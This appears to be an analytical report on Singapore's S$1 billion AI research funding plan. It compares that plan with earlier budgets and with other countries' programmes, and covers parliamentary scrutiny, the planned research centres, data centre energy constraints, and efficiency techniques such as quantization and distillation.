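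How the new money compares with the first S$500 million depends on how one counts the years. The Straits Times dates the first sum to "2019 to 2023" and the new one to "2025 to 2030". Officials have described both as five-year sums, although the second range is a year longer.

| How the years are counted | First S$500 million, per year | New S$1 billion, per year | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years each, as officials describe them | S$100 million | S$200 million | 2.0 times |
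| Every calendar year named (five and six) | S$100 million | S$167 million | 1.7 times |
| Last year minus first year (four and five) | S$125 million | S$200 million | 1.6 times |
| First sum stretched to cover 2024 as well | S$83 million | S$200 million | 2.4 times |

The usual description of the increase as a doubling is reasonable if both sums really cover five financial years. Counting the years in the same way for both pairs of published dates gives a 60% to 70% increase in annual funding. The last row allows for 2024, which falls between the two periods. AI research continued that year, so either the first sum lasted longer than its dates suggest or another budget filled the gap.

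The S$500 million figure is itself uncertain. When the government added S$180 million for AI under RIE2025, it said this was on top of S$500 million already committed for "AI-related activities" under RIE2020 (MDDI's *Two New National AI Programmes Launched*). That brings the earlier total to S$680 million, and the S$1 billion would be only about 1.5 times as much. The description is also further evidence that the S$500 million covered far more than AI Singapore. The Straits Times assigns its "over S$500 million" to both RIE2020 and RIE2025, so the two figures may cover different sets of projects with similar totals.

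Dedicated AI funding has probably still grown faster than Singapore's research budget as a whole. The first sum came from RIE2020 and RIE2025, which together were worth S$47 billion. RIE2025 and RIE2030 together are worth S$65 billion, or 38% more, and even the lower estimates of the increase in AI funding are above that. Adjusting for inflation would make both increases smaller.

The commitment is large for a single RIE2030 programme. The government gave S$800 million each to its new programmes for semiconductors, transport and decarbonisation, and S$350 million to the one for healthy ageing. But an even split of the AI money across its three areas would give each about S$67 million a year, and the fundamental research share would have to cover four priorities.

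### Totals that overlap

The 2.7% counts one programme, while the government's estimate that 7% of RIE2025 went to AI-linked work is a broader count. The 7% includes projects such as SIMFONI, a medical AI model that the health Domain pays for. AI's share of the research budget has therefore not fallen from 7% to 2.7%.

The government has not published the same broad count for RIE2030, so a fair comparison isn't possible. If the share stayed at 7%, AI-linked work would receive about S$2.6 billion, and the NAIRD Plan would be less than 40% of that. The total for AI-linked work may well be higher. Transport research under RIE2030 includes autonomous vehicles and robots, for example, and the government has promised extra money as needed for its National AI Missions, which promote AI in manufacturing, connectivity, finance and healthcare.

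Adding the S$1 billion to the S$2 billion would also be wrong, because the same grant can be part of both. Suppose a university won a S$5 million NAIRD grant in February 2026 and SNDE paid for it out of RIE2025. That S$5 million would be part of the S$1 billion, part of the S$2 billion for AI-linked work, and part of the roughly S$2 billion that SNDE had by the end of RIE2025. If the university spent the money in 2027, someone could easily count it a fourth time as AI research during RIE2030, and adding the four totals would then count S$5 million as S$20 million.

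Percentages can mislead in the same way. EDB's December 2025 report, *Singapore invests S$37 billion in RIE2030 research plan*, put the four Domains' S$10.8 billion at 29% of the budget, while the chart in the RIE2030 Plan shows the same amount as 36%. The 29% is a share of the full S$37 billion, and the 36% is a share of the S$31 billion that the government had allocated.

The government has also made other pledges of at least S$1 billion. In 2024 Teo said it would invest more than S$1 billion over five years in computing, talent and the AI industry. The NAIRD money is separate from that pledge, according to Tan in *Singapore grows local AI talent pool with $1 billion investment plan*, in the business magazine The Edge Singapore. RIE2030 includes a further S$1 billion for investment in technology start-ups, some of which will presumably work on AI.

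Both pledges are about S$1 billion, but their US dollar values differ because they were converted at different exchange rates. EDB's *Singapore's AI ambitions* gave the earlier AI allocation as US$743 million over five years, and The Nation gave the NAIRD money as US$779 million. A reader who sees only the US dollar figures could mistake the second pledge for a slightly enlarged version of the first.

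The two pledges are separate, but their purposes partly overlap because both pay for talent. The NAIRD Plan also continues existing schemes, such as the AI Visiting Professorship of 2024, which pays foreign researchers to work with local teams. Together, the two pledges total more than S$2 billion for AI, but only part of that is for research.

### Other governments

Governments define "AI research" differently, so international comparisons are rough. Measuring each programme as a share of GDP at least avoids exchange rates. RIE2030's S$7.4 billion a year is about 1% of GDP, so the NAIRD Plan's S$200 million a year is about 0.027%, or S$27 for every S$100,000 of GDP.

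Britain announced a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware in June 2026. According to The Business Times' *UK sets out £1.1 billion AI hardware plan with supercomputer, chip funding* (2026), £750 million of that is for a national supercomputer due in 2030, and £120 million will help British companies design and test new chips. Over the roughly four years until the supercomputer is due, the plan averages about £275 million a year.

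The European Commission said in October 2025 that it aimed to double the AI spending of Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme, to more than €3 billion a year. The US National Science Foundation and its partners announced US$100 million in July 2025 for a new group of AI research institutes. Such awards usually last about five years.

| Programme | What it covers | Per year | Share of GDP |
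|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, NAIRD Plan | Research centres, applied research, talent | S$200 million | 0.027% |
| Singapore, all AI-linked work in RIE2025 | AI projects in every field of public research | about S$400 million | about 0.07% |
| Britain, AI hardware plan | A supercomputer and chips | about £275 million | about 0.009% |
| European Union, Horizon Europe target | AI research and its use in other sciences | over €3 billion | about 0.017% |
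| United States, 2025 AI institutes | One group of university-led institutes | about US$20 million | under 0.0001% |

The NAIRD Plan is large for a country of Singapore's size, but the table does not show that Singapore outspends the others on AI research. The British figure leaves out research grants. The European figure leaves out member states' own spending, which is most of Europe's public research money. The American institutes are a tiny part of federal AI research, much of which the defence and energy departments pay for. Singapore's own two rows differ by a factor of about 2.5 only because the government counted different spending in each.

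Some programmes don't fit into such a table. South Korea's government has been running a tournament to find the country's best AI developers, with two winners due in early 2027. Start-ups and subsidiaries of the conglomerates LG and SK have taken part. The contest concentrates support on a few companies that build models, whereas the NAIRD Plan mainly supports researchers in public institutions.

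Singapore's spending remains small in absolute terms. A research centre has to pay international salaries and world prices for chips, however small the country's economy is. Spending as a share of GDP shows how much effort a government is making, but the cash amount is a better guide to what its researchers can afford.

### Is it enough?

Tan wrote in *Singapore embraces the AI revolution* that the government's AI spending is "a drop in the ocean" compared with that of American technology companies. Meta alone expected to spend up to US$135 billion (S$172 billion) in 2026 on AI-related capital investment, mainly infrastructure. At that rate, it would spend S$1 billion in just over two days.

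The comparison shows that Singapore could not use the money to build models that rival those of the largest companies. In the 2026 budget speech, the government said that Singapore's advantage lay in deploying AI effectively, responsibly and fast, not in building the largest models (Singapore Budget's *Harness AI As A Strategic Advantage*). Teo had said in 2024 that the country was not trying to become an AI superpower.

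Ben Leong, a computer scientist at NUS, told Tan that Singapore could not be first or second in AI and should look for niches that suit it. Raen Lim of the survey company Qualtrics suggested responsible AI as one. In Qualtrics's survey, 68% of consumers in Singapore saw AI as good for society, but only 40% trusted organisations to use it responsibly. That gap is a reason to study trust, though better research will not close it unless the organisations change their behaviour.

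Manik Bhandari of the consultancy EY recommended that the government concentrate its money on a few big bets to improve the odds of one outstanding success. The plan partly follows this advice, since there will be fewer new centres than company AI centres, and each will receive a larger investment. But the four research priorities are broad, and the S$1 billion also has to pay for applied research and scholarships. Without a breakdown of the spending, nobody outside the government can judge how concentrated the funding is.

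The venture capitalist Magnus Grimeland wanted the government to put even more effort into AI, and argued that it could help young AI companies by becoming their first customer. Buying from them would do little for fundamental research, which has no product to sell. In The Star's *Singapore must train more people to build AI, top official says* (2026), Leslie Teo, a senior director at AI Singapore, warned that the country risked producing certified users of AI when it also needed people who could build it. This criticism applies more to the wider AI effort than to the NAIRD Plan, whose talent money is mostly for future researchers.

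### Questions in Parliament

Members of Parliament asked more about results and transparency than about whether S$1 billion was the right amount. On 12 February 2026, opposition member Gerald Giam asked what the government expected to spend on its strategies for an "AI-empowered economy", and whether it would fund ambitious projects through a state-owned AI company. MDDI (2026) gave no figure and referred him to the coming budget. It did not directly answer the question about a state company, saying only that Singapore would use both local capabilities and international partners.

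In the budget debate on 24 February, members from both sides wanted measurable results from the government's AI programmes. Yip Hon Weng and Mariam Jaafar, of the governing party, were among those who asked which measures the government would publish each year. Suggestions reported in The Straits Times (Lee, 2026, *Budget debate*) included the net number of new jobs and the share of small companies that had taken AI beyond the trial stage. Pritam Singh, who leads the opposition Workers' Party, wanted the government to set clear requirements before paying out AI grants. Jasmin Lau, a minister of state in Teo's ministry, replied that the government would be accountable but did not want heavy paperwork to drive small companies away.

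These demands were mainly about the adoption of AI, and the suggested measures would be a poor fit for a research programme. A new centre for fundamental research could do excellent work for five years without helping any small companies. But the members' general point applies to the NAIRD Plan, because the government has published no measures for it.

The sharpest challenge concerned public research as a whole. On 26 February Kenneth Tiong of the Workers' Party said that Singapore had committed about S$125 billion to research since 1991 and had seen few commercial successes. The biotechnology company Mirxes was the only one to reach a billion-dollar stock market listing, in 2025. Tiong also listed four drug companies that had left, including Pfizer and Novartis (The Online Citizen, *Kenneth Tiong questions R&D returns; PM Wong defends Temasek mandate in Parliament*, 2026).

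The eight national plans do add up to S$125 billion, but that includes S$37 billion for RIE2030, which had not yet begun. Without RIE2030, the total is S$88.5 billion, and agencies had not finished spending the last S$28 billion of it. Tiong's point still holds, since S$88.5 billion is a great deal of money for one such listing.

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong called the criticism one-sided. The government also tracks jobs, higher incomes, benefits to local suppliers, companies' own research spending and academic publications. It wants strong basic research as well as commercial success. But Wong agreed that officials who oversee research funding can be too risk-averse, and that Singapore could capture more of the value its research creates.

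Stock market listings are a poor test of the new AI centres, because Teo wants them to publish their discoveries openly. Some of Wong's measures would be little better. Singapore's citation ranking in AI has almost no room to rise. Companies' research spending could rise because of the centres, or because Google and other firms were expanding in Singapore anyway. Separating these effects would require a baseline from before the centres opened and an estimate of what companies would have spent without them.

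## The new AI research centres and Singapore's earlier ones

The government can still collect such a baseline, because by early December 2026 it had not announced the opening of any of the new AI research centres of excellence (RCEs). It has described them only in outline. Each will bring together established and younger scientists to work on what Teo called "long-term, difficult questions". Teo expects the centres to work with other laboratories in Singapore and abroad, and to train future researchers. The RIE2030 Plan adds that "globally leading AI researchers" will head them.

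### Two kinds of centre with similar names

Companies in Singapore have set up more than 70 AI Centres of Excellence, up from more than 60 in January 2026, and use them mostly to improve their own business. According to the Singapore government's May 2026 update of the national AI strategy, the insurer Manulife opened one to improve its customer service, and staff at the used-car marketplace Carro use theirs to build software agents for routine work.

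| | New AI research centres | Company AI centres |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Universities and state research institutes | Companies |
| Work | Long-term research questions | Business uses of AI |
| Results | Open publication | Mostly products and tools for the company or its customers |
| Number | Not announced, but fewer than the company centres | More than 70 |
| Money | Part of the S$1 billion, in a share the government has not published | Varies widely |
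| Position in December 2026 | None announced as open | In operation |

The two columns overlap in practice. Sea, which owns the online marketplace Shopee, trains its own foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses). In May 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia announced a research laboratory in Singapore to work on robots, autonomous vehicles and cheaper, more energy-efficient computing. The government has chosen much the same subjects for its own centres.

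Each public centre will probably have more money than a typical company centre, but not more than the biggest company laboratories. EDB's *OpenAI, NVIDIA and KPMG among major firms* reports that OpenAI committed more than S$300 million to an applied AI laboratory in Singapore in May 2026, but gives no period for the spending. If the S$1 billion were split evenly between the plan's three areas, the new public centres would get about S$333 million in total.

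Some other centres are easy to confuse with the RCEs because public institutions run them. A*STAR hosts an AI Centre of Excellence for manufacturing, and the Singapore University of Technology and Design is a partner in one for construction and building management. Both aim to solve an industry's practical problems. The second opened in February 2026, a few weeks after Teo's speech, but it is not one of the new research centres.

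### What the centres will study

Besides resource-efficient and responsible AI, the centres will study emerging AI methodologies and general-purpose AI, which need a fuller explanation.

Emerging AI methodologies are ways of building AI that researchers are still working out. The May strategy update gives agentic, embodied and physical AI as examples. Agentic AI plans a task and carries out the steps itself, often using other software. Embodied AI controls a body, such as a robot or a car, and responds to what its sensors detect. Physical AI is a looser term for AI that models the physical world and acts in it, so it includes most embodied AI.

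One research question about agents is how they can notice an early mistake before they build on it. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and it can't correct them. Its chance of completing a task of 100 steps is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

At 99.9% accuracy per step, the chance rises to about 90%. An agent that can detect and undo its own errors could do as well without becoming more accurate at each step. A comparable question for embodied AI is how much real-world practice a robot needs after training in simulation. Practice is easy to provide in simulation, but simulation doesn't exactly reproduce real conditions, such as a wet warehouse floor.

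Embodied AI looks like a better choice than AI agents for a new public centre. Companies already sell agents, and the government describes them as planning and carrying out tasks with growing autonomy, while it calls embodied AI "still nascent". Singapore can also offer researchers places to test robots, such as the Punggol Digital District, where companies including Grab and DHL are trying them for security, cleaning and delivery. But the RIE2030 transport programme funds research on embodied AI, so a new centre would need to avoid repeating that work.

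A single general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task. SELENA+ only screens photographs of the retina, whereas a general-purpose model might also summarise the patient's records and draft a letter to the doctor.

Researchers would like to know how far learning in one field helps such a model in another, for example whether training on thousands of biology papers makes it better at predicting how a protein behaves. Gregory Lau, a doctoral student at NUS, is working on a related project. According to a Straits Times report on the JTC website, the project aims to build models that help scientists design proteins by combining research papers, experimental and simulation data, three-dimensional structures and amino acid sequences.

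The government's commitment to the fourth priority, general-purpose AI, is uncertain. The May update's list omits it, but the RIE2030 Plan included it again in August. The May list introduces its items with "such as", so the omission may not reflect a change in priorities.

### What a public centre can add to general-purpose AI

A Singaporean centre could study how such models work without building them. At NTU, Tao Dacheng leads a publicly funded programme on why large models learn, when they fail and how they memorise. Companies study these questions too, but they have less reason to publish results that make their products look bad. A university group can also compare models from several makers.

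To see what happens inside a model, scientists need its parameters, which the makers of the leading closed models do not release. Scientists can study open models instead, but a finding about a small open model may not hold for a much larger one. They can also test a closed model's answers without its parameters, but such tests show less about why the model failed.

Regional data is another possible contribution. In October 2026 NTU and Google signed a memorandum of understanding on subjects including regional-language models, scientific research and AI safety. Xinhua's *NTU Singapore, Google deepen AI collaboration* (2026) reports that the two will work with AI Singapore on open datasets that capture features of Southeast Asian languages. Such a dataset can improve every later model, including those of the big companies. The agreement also shows how much universities depend on those companies,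 since NTU's new secure environment for scientific research will run on Google's cloud.

Swiss universities have gone further and trained an open general-purpose model on a public supercomputer. Christian Wolfrum, who became executive chairman of AI Singapore in July 2026, knows that approach well. He helped set up the Swiss AI Initiative while at ETH Zurich, according to MDDI. A Swiss-style model would give Singapore's researchers full access to the training data and method, which they don't get when they adapt a model from Google or Alibaba. But training one would take computing time and staff that could go to cheaper research. With four priorities to cover, the new centres would probably get more from studying and testing general-purpose models than from training one.

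### The position in December 2026

Web and news searches on 6 December 2026 found no call for proposals, chosen host, director, budget or opening date for any of the AI research centres. The ten newest entries in NRF's *Resources*, which lists press releases, speeches and answers to Parliament, go back to late June, and none is about the centres. When MDDI appointed Wolfrum, it gave AI Singapore a stronger role in delivering the NAIRD Plan but did not name a centre or say who would run one. In August, the RIE2030 Plan still said the centres "will be established".

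Officials may have invited proposals or begun negotiating with possible directors without announcing it. Ten months is also a fairly short time to persuade a leading scientist to move country. But Singapore's first research centres came faster. The government set up the original RCE scheme in 2007 and opened the first centre on 7 December that year.

The delay matters more because the AI funding runs from 2025 to 2030. A centre that opens in mid-2027 will have about three and a half years before the end of 2030 and will spend part of that time hiring. Unless its funding continues into the next research plan, it will struggle to take on the long-term questions it was set up to study.

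### Seven centres since 2007

The NRF and the education ministry created the first RCEs to raise the standard of research in local universities. The government's RIE2025 report describes their purpose as "long-term, investigator-led fundamental research". "Investigator-led" means that the scientists choose the problems. The AI centres will start with more direction from the government, which has picked their subjects, but the subjects are broad enough to leave a director plenty of choice.

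NUS and NTU have hosted seven such centres between them, none of which was mainly an AI centre. NUS's *Research Capabilities* lists four at NUS, for quantum technologies, cancer, mechanobiology (how physical forces affect cells) and functional intelligent materials. NTU has hosted the other three, which study natural hazards, microbial communities and the measurement of biological molecules.

The government has kept centres going in different ways after their first years. The Earth Observatory of Singapore became an RCE in June 2008. NTU's *Breaking Boundaries in Innovation* lists it as a former RCE but describes its work on hazards and climate change as continuing. The microbiology centre, SCELSE, is now an autonomous institute. The quantum centre received more core funding and later became a national centre. These cases suggest that a successful centre can outlast its original grant, and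 that the government should expect to keep paying, because a centre with permanent staff and specialised laboratories is hard to close.

### The Centre for Quantum Technologies

The Centre for Quantum Technologies (CQT) at NUS is the oldest of the seven and the one officials mention most often. The NRF and the education ministry initially gave it S$158 million, according to CQT's announcement of a later round of core funding. Core funding pays for the centre itself, so its director can hire people and start work without winning a separate grant for each project. Artur Ekert, a pioneer of quantum cryptography, led the centre from 2007 to 2020. It now has more than 150 researchers and support staff.

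Singapore opened CQT six years before Britain announced its £270 million national quantum programme in 2013. In 2024 the government made CQT a flagship national research centre under a new National Quantum Strategy, as OpenGov Asia reported. An NRF official said the change would help the centre train people for universities and industry.

If fundamental research gets S$333 million and each AI centre costs as much as the founding grant, S$158 million, the new plan could afford roughly two. Inflation since 2007 would reduce that number, but a longer funding period could raise it by leaving some of the cost to a later plan. Australia's centres are smaller. In December 2025 its research council awarded A$279 million to eight new ones, or about A$35 million each, according to the Royal Society of NSW's *Society Fellows and Award Winners lead four 2026 ARC Centres of Excellence* (2025). At that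 size, Singapore could afford around ten AI centres, but each would have far less to offer a famous director.

CQT has a strong scientific record, and in 2025 it ranked sixth among the world's quantum centres by h-index. A centre's h-index is the largest number h for which it has h papers with at least h citations each. The measure rewards a steady supply of well-cited work, but it also favours large centres and old ones, since an h-index can rise with time but can't fall. CQT had an 18-year head start on a centre founded in 2025, and the ranking doesn't account for what each centre cost.

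The commercial results took much longer. SpeQtral, a company that grew out of CQT, makes equipment for secure communication by satellite and worked with a British public laboratory to develop a satellite about the size of a microwave oven. Another local company, Horizon Quantum, was founded by Joseph Fitzsimons, a former CQT researcher. It installed Singapore's first commercial-grade quantum computer in December 2025 and listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange in 2026, 19 years after CQT opened.

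Foreign companies have come as well. The American company Quantinuum is setting up a research and operations centre in Singapore and has agreed to install one of its Helios quantum computers there, the first outside the United States. CQT's expertise presumably helped attract it, but the government was also offering a partnership and had started five national quantum programmes, so the original S$158 million does not account for all of this.

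The new AI centres will face more competition for staff than CQT did. CQT entered a small field that few companies cared about, so it could become a leading centre by hiring good people early. In 2026 the researchers that the AI centres want to hire can work for Google DeepMind or OpenAI without leaving Singapore. AI research can also reach the market much sooner, so the centres need not wait 19 years for a commercial result, but they may lose their best staff as soon as they produce one.

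### A few large centres or many small grants

The S$158 million that founded CQT would also fund 48 NRF Fellowships at the maximum award. These fellowships give early-career researchers up to S$3.25 million over five years, according to FundIt's *NRF Fellowship in Singapore*. AI Singapore's 2025 call for research on the governance of AI offered up to S$1.2 million for a project of up to three years, according to its *AI Research-Governance* (2025). The same S$158 million would fund about 130 such projects at the maximum grant.

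Supporters of large centres can point to shared equipment and engineers that no single project could afford. Secure funding also helps centres recruit, since few prominent scientists will move their families across the world for a three-year grant. But many small grants spread the risk, because reviewers are bad at predicting which ideas will work, and when they fund 48 people, a few bad choices do little harm. Small grants also let young researchers follow ideas that a centre's director would have turned down.

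Much of the disagreement is about how results grow with the size of a grant. Suppose the value of a team's work rises with the square root of its money. One team with S$100 million then produces $\sqrt{100} = 10$ units of research, while four teams with S$25 million each produce

$$4 \times \sqrt{25} = 20$$

Splitting the money among four small teams doubles the output, but not if the experiment needs S$60 million of computing before it produces anything. In that case, the teams produce nothing unless they share computing.

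Studies of real grants partly support both sides. In 2013 the biologists Jean-Michel Fortin and David Currie compared Canadian researchers who held government grants of different sizes. Those with more money had more scientific impact, but less per dollar, as the square-root example would predict. That favours smaller grants, at least in chemistry and the parts of biology they studied. But Fortin and Currie compared individual researchers, and did not test whether a centre with shared facilities does better than the same people working separately.

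In 2011, the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso found that American biomedical scientists with long-term support from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder that tolerates early failure, produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate than similarly accomplished scientists on ordinary government grants. This is good evidence for generous, patient funding. But the institute funds individual scientists, so a government could copy its approach without building a centre.

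Evidence from Singapore supports the same conclusion. The government reports that research by holders of NRF Fellowships and Investigatorships is cited two to three times as often as research by their colleagues at the same institutions. The NRF picks people who are already promising, so the grants explain only part of the difference. Even so, the result is impressive for grants about 2% the size of CQT's founding grant.

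Large centres and small grants also work together. Fitzsimons was already a senior research fellow at CQT when he won an NRF Fellowship worth up to S$3 million to start his own group, as AZoQuantum's *Two CQT Researchers Receive Singapore NRF Fellowship* reported. Horizon Quantum's success could be credited to either CQT or the fellowship, because no one can show what Fitzsimons would have done with only one of them.

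Investigator-led projects received 14% of Singapore's academic research money under RIE2025, Gan Kim Yong told Parliament on the prime minister's behalf in a reply that the NRF published in October 2026. Because that share is so small, an extra dollar may well do more good in individual projects than in a centre. The government plans to increase funding for both, and will expand the NRF Fellowships and Investigatorships under RIE2030 as the number of strong applicants grows.

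Whether a centre is the best way to fund AI research probably depends on the subject. Embodied AI suits a centre because a robot laboratory is expensive and several teams can share it. Research on why models fail often needs a few good people and some computing time, which the government could provide through small grants and a shared supercomputer. If the government builds a centre for each of its four priorities by default, it will spend more than some of the research needs.

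### Publishing openly and keeping the benefits

Teo's wish for open publication can conflict with the government's promise under RIE2030 to earn more from public research through licences, new companies and partnerships with industry. The conflict is limited because Singapore earns little from licences. Its public research institutions earned S$12 million to S$24 million a year from them between 2018 and 2023, well under 1% of public research spending. The government admits that its universities earn far less this way than Harvard, Stanford or the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Over the past ten years, public institutions filed about 8,000 patents and commercialised about 20% of them, usually within two to four years, by which time an AI method may be out of date.

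A centre can also apply for a patent first and publish afterwards, but it has to choose whether to give away a finished model. AI Singapore gives away SEA-LION, and the government counts more than 60 deployments across the region. GoTo, an Indonesian company, built its own model, Sahabat-AI, on SEA-LION and uses it in its Gojek app, so much of the direct benefit goes to GoTo and its customers. Singapore gets influence and experience, which are real benefits but hard to value.

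AutoCodeRover, an AI agent that works on software code, had a different outcome. Researchers at NUS developed it, and the Swiss company Sonar bought it in 2025. Sonar kept the development work in Singapore, according to EDB's *The latest in Singapore's AI scene that businesses should know* (2026). EDB chose a favourable example, but it still shows how a country can benefit from research it no longer owns, as long as the people who understand that research stay.

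The government's own measures only partly reflect this. NRF told Parliament in *Rate of Commercial Viability of RIE funded Deep Tech Projects* (2026) that it judges advanced technology projects by licensing, growth in skills and capabilities, start-up growth and private investment. Licensing will be the least useful of these for centres that publish openly. It would be more revealing to count how many of a centre's former researchers still work in Singapore five years after leaving, and how many local companies have hired them.

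## Research on AI that needs less energy and computing

Of the four priorities for the new centres, resource-efficient AI is the most closely tied to Singapore's own circumstances. The country has about 740 square kilometres of land and, as Teo said in January, one of the densest concentrations of data centre capacity in its region. It generates nearly all its electricity from imported gas (96%, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Singapore lifts data center moratorium but sets conditions*). Data centres used 7% of the country's electricity in 2020, and w.media's *Singapore to Lift Moratorium on Data Centres BUT with Prerequisites* cites an estimate of 12% by 2030.

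### The limits on data centres

In 2019 the government stopped the growth of data centres for three years while it studied how to reconcile them with its climate commitments. It has since made operators compete for small amounts of capacity. Four operators won a total of 80 megawatts (MW) in 2023, and another four won 50 MW each in August 2026, beating more than 16 other proposals. *Singapore approves 200MW data centre expansion with green energy* (Koh, 2026) reports that the new winners must use liquid cooling and get at least half their power from sources such as biomethane, low-carbon hydrogen and solar panels built into walls.

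Lee (2026), in *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*, reported in October 2026 that about 70 data centres had more than 1.6 gigawatts (GW) of "existing" capacity. That figure is slightly misleading because it includes the 200 MW from August, which the government had allocated only provisionally (Xinhua, *Singapore allocates 200MW data center capacity to 4 operators*, 2026). Capacity in operation is probably closer to the "over 1.4 GW" that MDDI (2026) gave Parliament in February. In 2021, capacity was about 1 GW, according to a minister's reply on the website of the Leader of the Opposition, *STEPS TO REDUCE CARBON FOOTPRINT OF DATA CENTRES IN SINGAPORE* (2022).

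Teo's "headroom for up to 50% growth" would add about 700 MW to Singapore's existing 1.4 GW of data centre capacity. The Green Data Centre Roadmap of May 2024 accounts for at least 500 MW of that, with 300 MW in the near term and 200 MW reserved for operators that use green energy, according to EDB's *Singapore to expand data centre capacity by at least one third*. The rest may come from a low-carbon data centre park on Jurong Island. In 2025, JTC announced plans for up to 700 MW there, but some of the roadmap's capacity will also go to the park.

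It is unclear how this growth fits with net-zero emissions by 2050. He Ting Ru asked what share of electricity data centres would use after the expansion. The trade ministry (MTI) gave no forecast in its *Written reply to PQ on Electricity consumption when data centres' capacities rise* (2025), and said only that the growth was in line with national emissions peaking in 2028. The government hopes to clean up the grid with solar power, imported electricity and newer low-carbon technologies, but until it does, most extra computing will require burning more gas.

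Parliament passed a law in October 2026 that lets the government set efficiency limits for every data centre whose computing equipment needs at least 3 MW. The first limits will apply to old and new buildings. According to MDDI's *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy* (2026), the government can later add rules for computing equipment and water. It can also enforce the promises operators make when they compete for capacity.

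So far, Singapore has made more progress with rules than with research. In 2024, He Ting Ru asked which breakthroughs in data centre efficiency Singapore's companies and institutes had achieved during the pause, and whether anyone was using them at scale. *MCI's response to PQ on advancements in Data Centre efficiency* (MDDI, 2024) cites two useful measures, neither of which is a research breakthrough: the pilot competition for capacity, and a new standard for running data centres safely at higher temperatures, which reduces the energy needed for cooling.

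### How far the comparison with water goes

Teo's comparison with NEWater is apt in some respects. Singapore's lack of water gave it a reason to keep paying for research when other countries could wait. The national water agency tried recycling wastewater in the 1970s and gave up because the membranes were costly and unreliable. It tried again in 1998, when membranes had improved, and opened the first NEWater plants in 2003. Much of the agency's achievement was combining technology from elsewhere and proving the result safe. Singapore could do the same with efficient AI, since it is unlikely to invent most of the methods.

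The comparison with water is weaker when it comes to who would use the results. One public agency runs Singapore's water supply, so it could build the plants itself once the technology worked. No Singaporean agency decides how Google or OpenAI designs a model, or which model a bank in Singapore rents. The physical problem also differs, because a treatment plant recovers used water, while a data centre turns electricity into low-grade heat, which can't run another computer. Efficiency research can only reduce the electricity each task needs, and people may respond by running more tasks.

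Data centres and chip factories, which AI depends on, are among Singapore's largest industrial users of water. The RIE2030 Plan includes a programme to help them recycle more of it. The environment part of the research budget, not the NAIRD Plan, pays for that programme.

### Where the energy goes

AI models use energy when they are trained and each time someone runs them, which is called inference. Singapore's officials have tended to use training as their example of the problem. In Ethos, they cite an estimate that training one large model emits about 300 tons of carbon dioxide, compared with 5 tons a year for an average person. One training run therefore emits about as much as 60 people do in a year, which is small for something that hundreds of millions of people might use.

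As a rough rule, a model with $N$ parameters needs about $6N$ calculations per token in training and $2N$ in inference. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens has therefore used as much computing for inference as for training after processing 45 trillion tokens in inference. If 100 million users each use 10,000 tokens a day, that takes 45 days.

Training Singapore's public AI models uses little electricity. Continued pre-training of both SEA-LION version 4.8 models took about 9,600 chip-hours. At the chips' maximum power of 700 watts, that is 6.7 megawatt-hours, which 1.6 GW of data centres would use in 15 seconds at full power. Making AI Singapore's training more efficient would therefore save almost no electricity nationally. Research can save much more only if the companies that fill the data centres adopt it.

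Computer chips often use more energy moving data than calculating with it. Mark Horowitz of Stanford University estimated in 2014 that fetching a 32-bit number from main memory took about 640 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while multiplying two such numbers took about 4. Newer chips use less energy for both, but the gap is still large. Most of the methods below save energy partly by moving less data.

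Cooling and power conversion add to the bill. Engineers measure this overhead by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total energy a data centre uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.3, even perfect cooling would save only

$$\frac{0.3}{1.3} \approx 23\%$$

of the total. Singapore's standard for computing equipment aims to save at least 30% of the equipment's energy, according to IMDA's *Green Data Centre (DC) Roadmap*. That would be worth more than eliminating all the overhead, since equipment that uses less energy also needs less cooling. Once buildings are reasonably efficient, the largest remaining savings are in chips and software, and this is the best argument for adding a research programme to the building rules.

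### Lower numerical precision

Developers usually store each parameter of a trained model as a 16-bit number. Quantization replaces it with a shorter one. With 4 bits there are only 16 possible values, so the software divides the parameters into small groups and gives each group its own scale $s$. It then stores each parameter $w$ as a whole number and recovers an approximation when it needs it:

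$$\hat{w} = s \times \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{s}\right)$$

If the scale is 0.1, a parameter of 0.234 is stored as 2 and used as 0.2, an error of 0.034. Better methods adjust the remaining parameters to compensate for such errors, or protect the parameters that matter most.

For a model with 70 billion parameters, 16 bits (2 bytes) each come to 140 gigabytes (GB), which almost fills the 141 GB of memory on one of Nvidia's H200 chips and leaves no room to work. To write one token for a single user, the chip has to read every parameter once. The H200 can read at most 4,800 GB per second, which limits its speed:

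| Bits per parameter | Memory | Time to read all parameters | Most tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 140 GB | 29 milliseconds | 34 |
| 8 | 70 GB | 15 milliseconds | 69 |
| 4 | 35 GB | 7 milliseconds | 137 |

The scales add about 1 GB to the 4-bit version. Real systems also serve many users at once, so reading the parameters once produces a token for each user. This reduces the advantage of 4 bits, though the memory saved lets the chip serve more users.

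The loss of accuracy depends on the task. *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (Kurtic, Marques and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 500,000 tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 models, including one with 70 billion parameters. Eight-bit floating-point versions lost almost no accuracy, and versions with 4-bit parameters did nearly as well. But *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger losses when models worked with long documents. One common 4-bit method reduced the 70-billion-parameter Llama's performance by 32% on a task where Alibaba's similar-sized Qwen held up well. The losses also tended to be larger in languages other than English.

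That last finding matters in Singapore because a hospital there could compress a model to fit its own machine, test it only on short English questions, and miss a serious loss of accuracy on long records in Tamil or Malay.

### Smaller models and models that run in part

Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one, as AI Singapore did with SEA-LION. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its R1 model solved 79.8% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, while a 14-billion-parameter model trained on R1's answers solved 69.7%. R1 has 671 billion parameters, so at the same precision the small model needs about one-fiftieth of the memory. Whether the saving justifies the lower accuracy depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. DeepSeek also had to pay to train R1 before it could make the small model.

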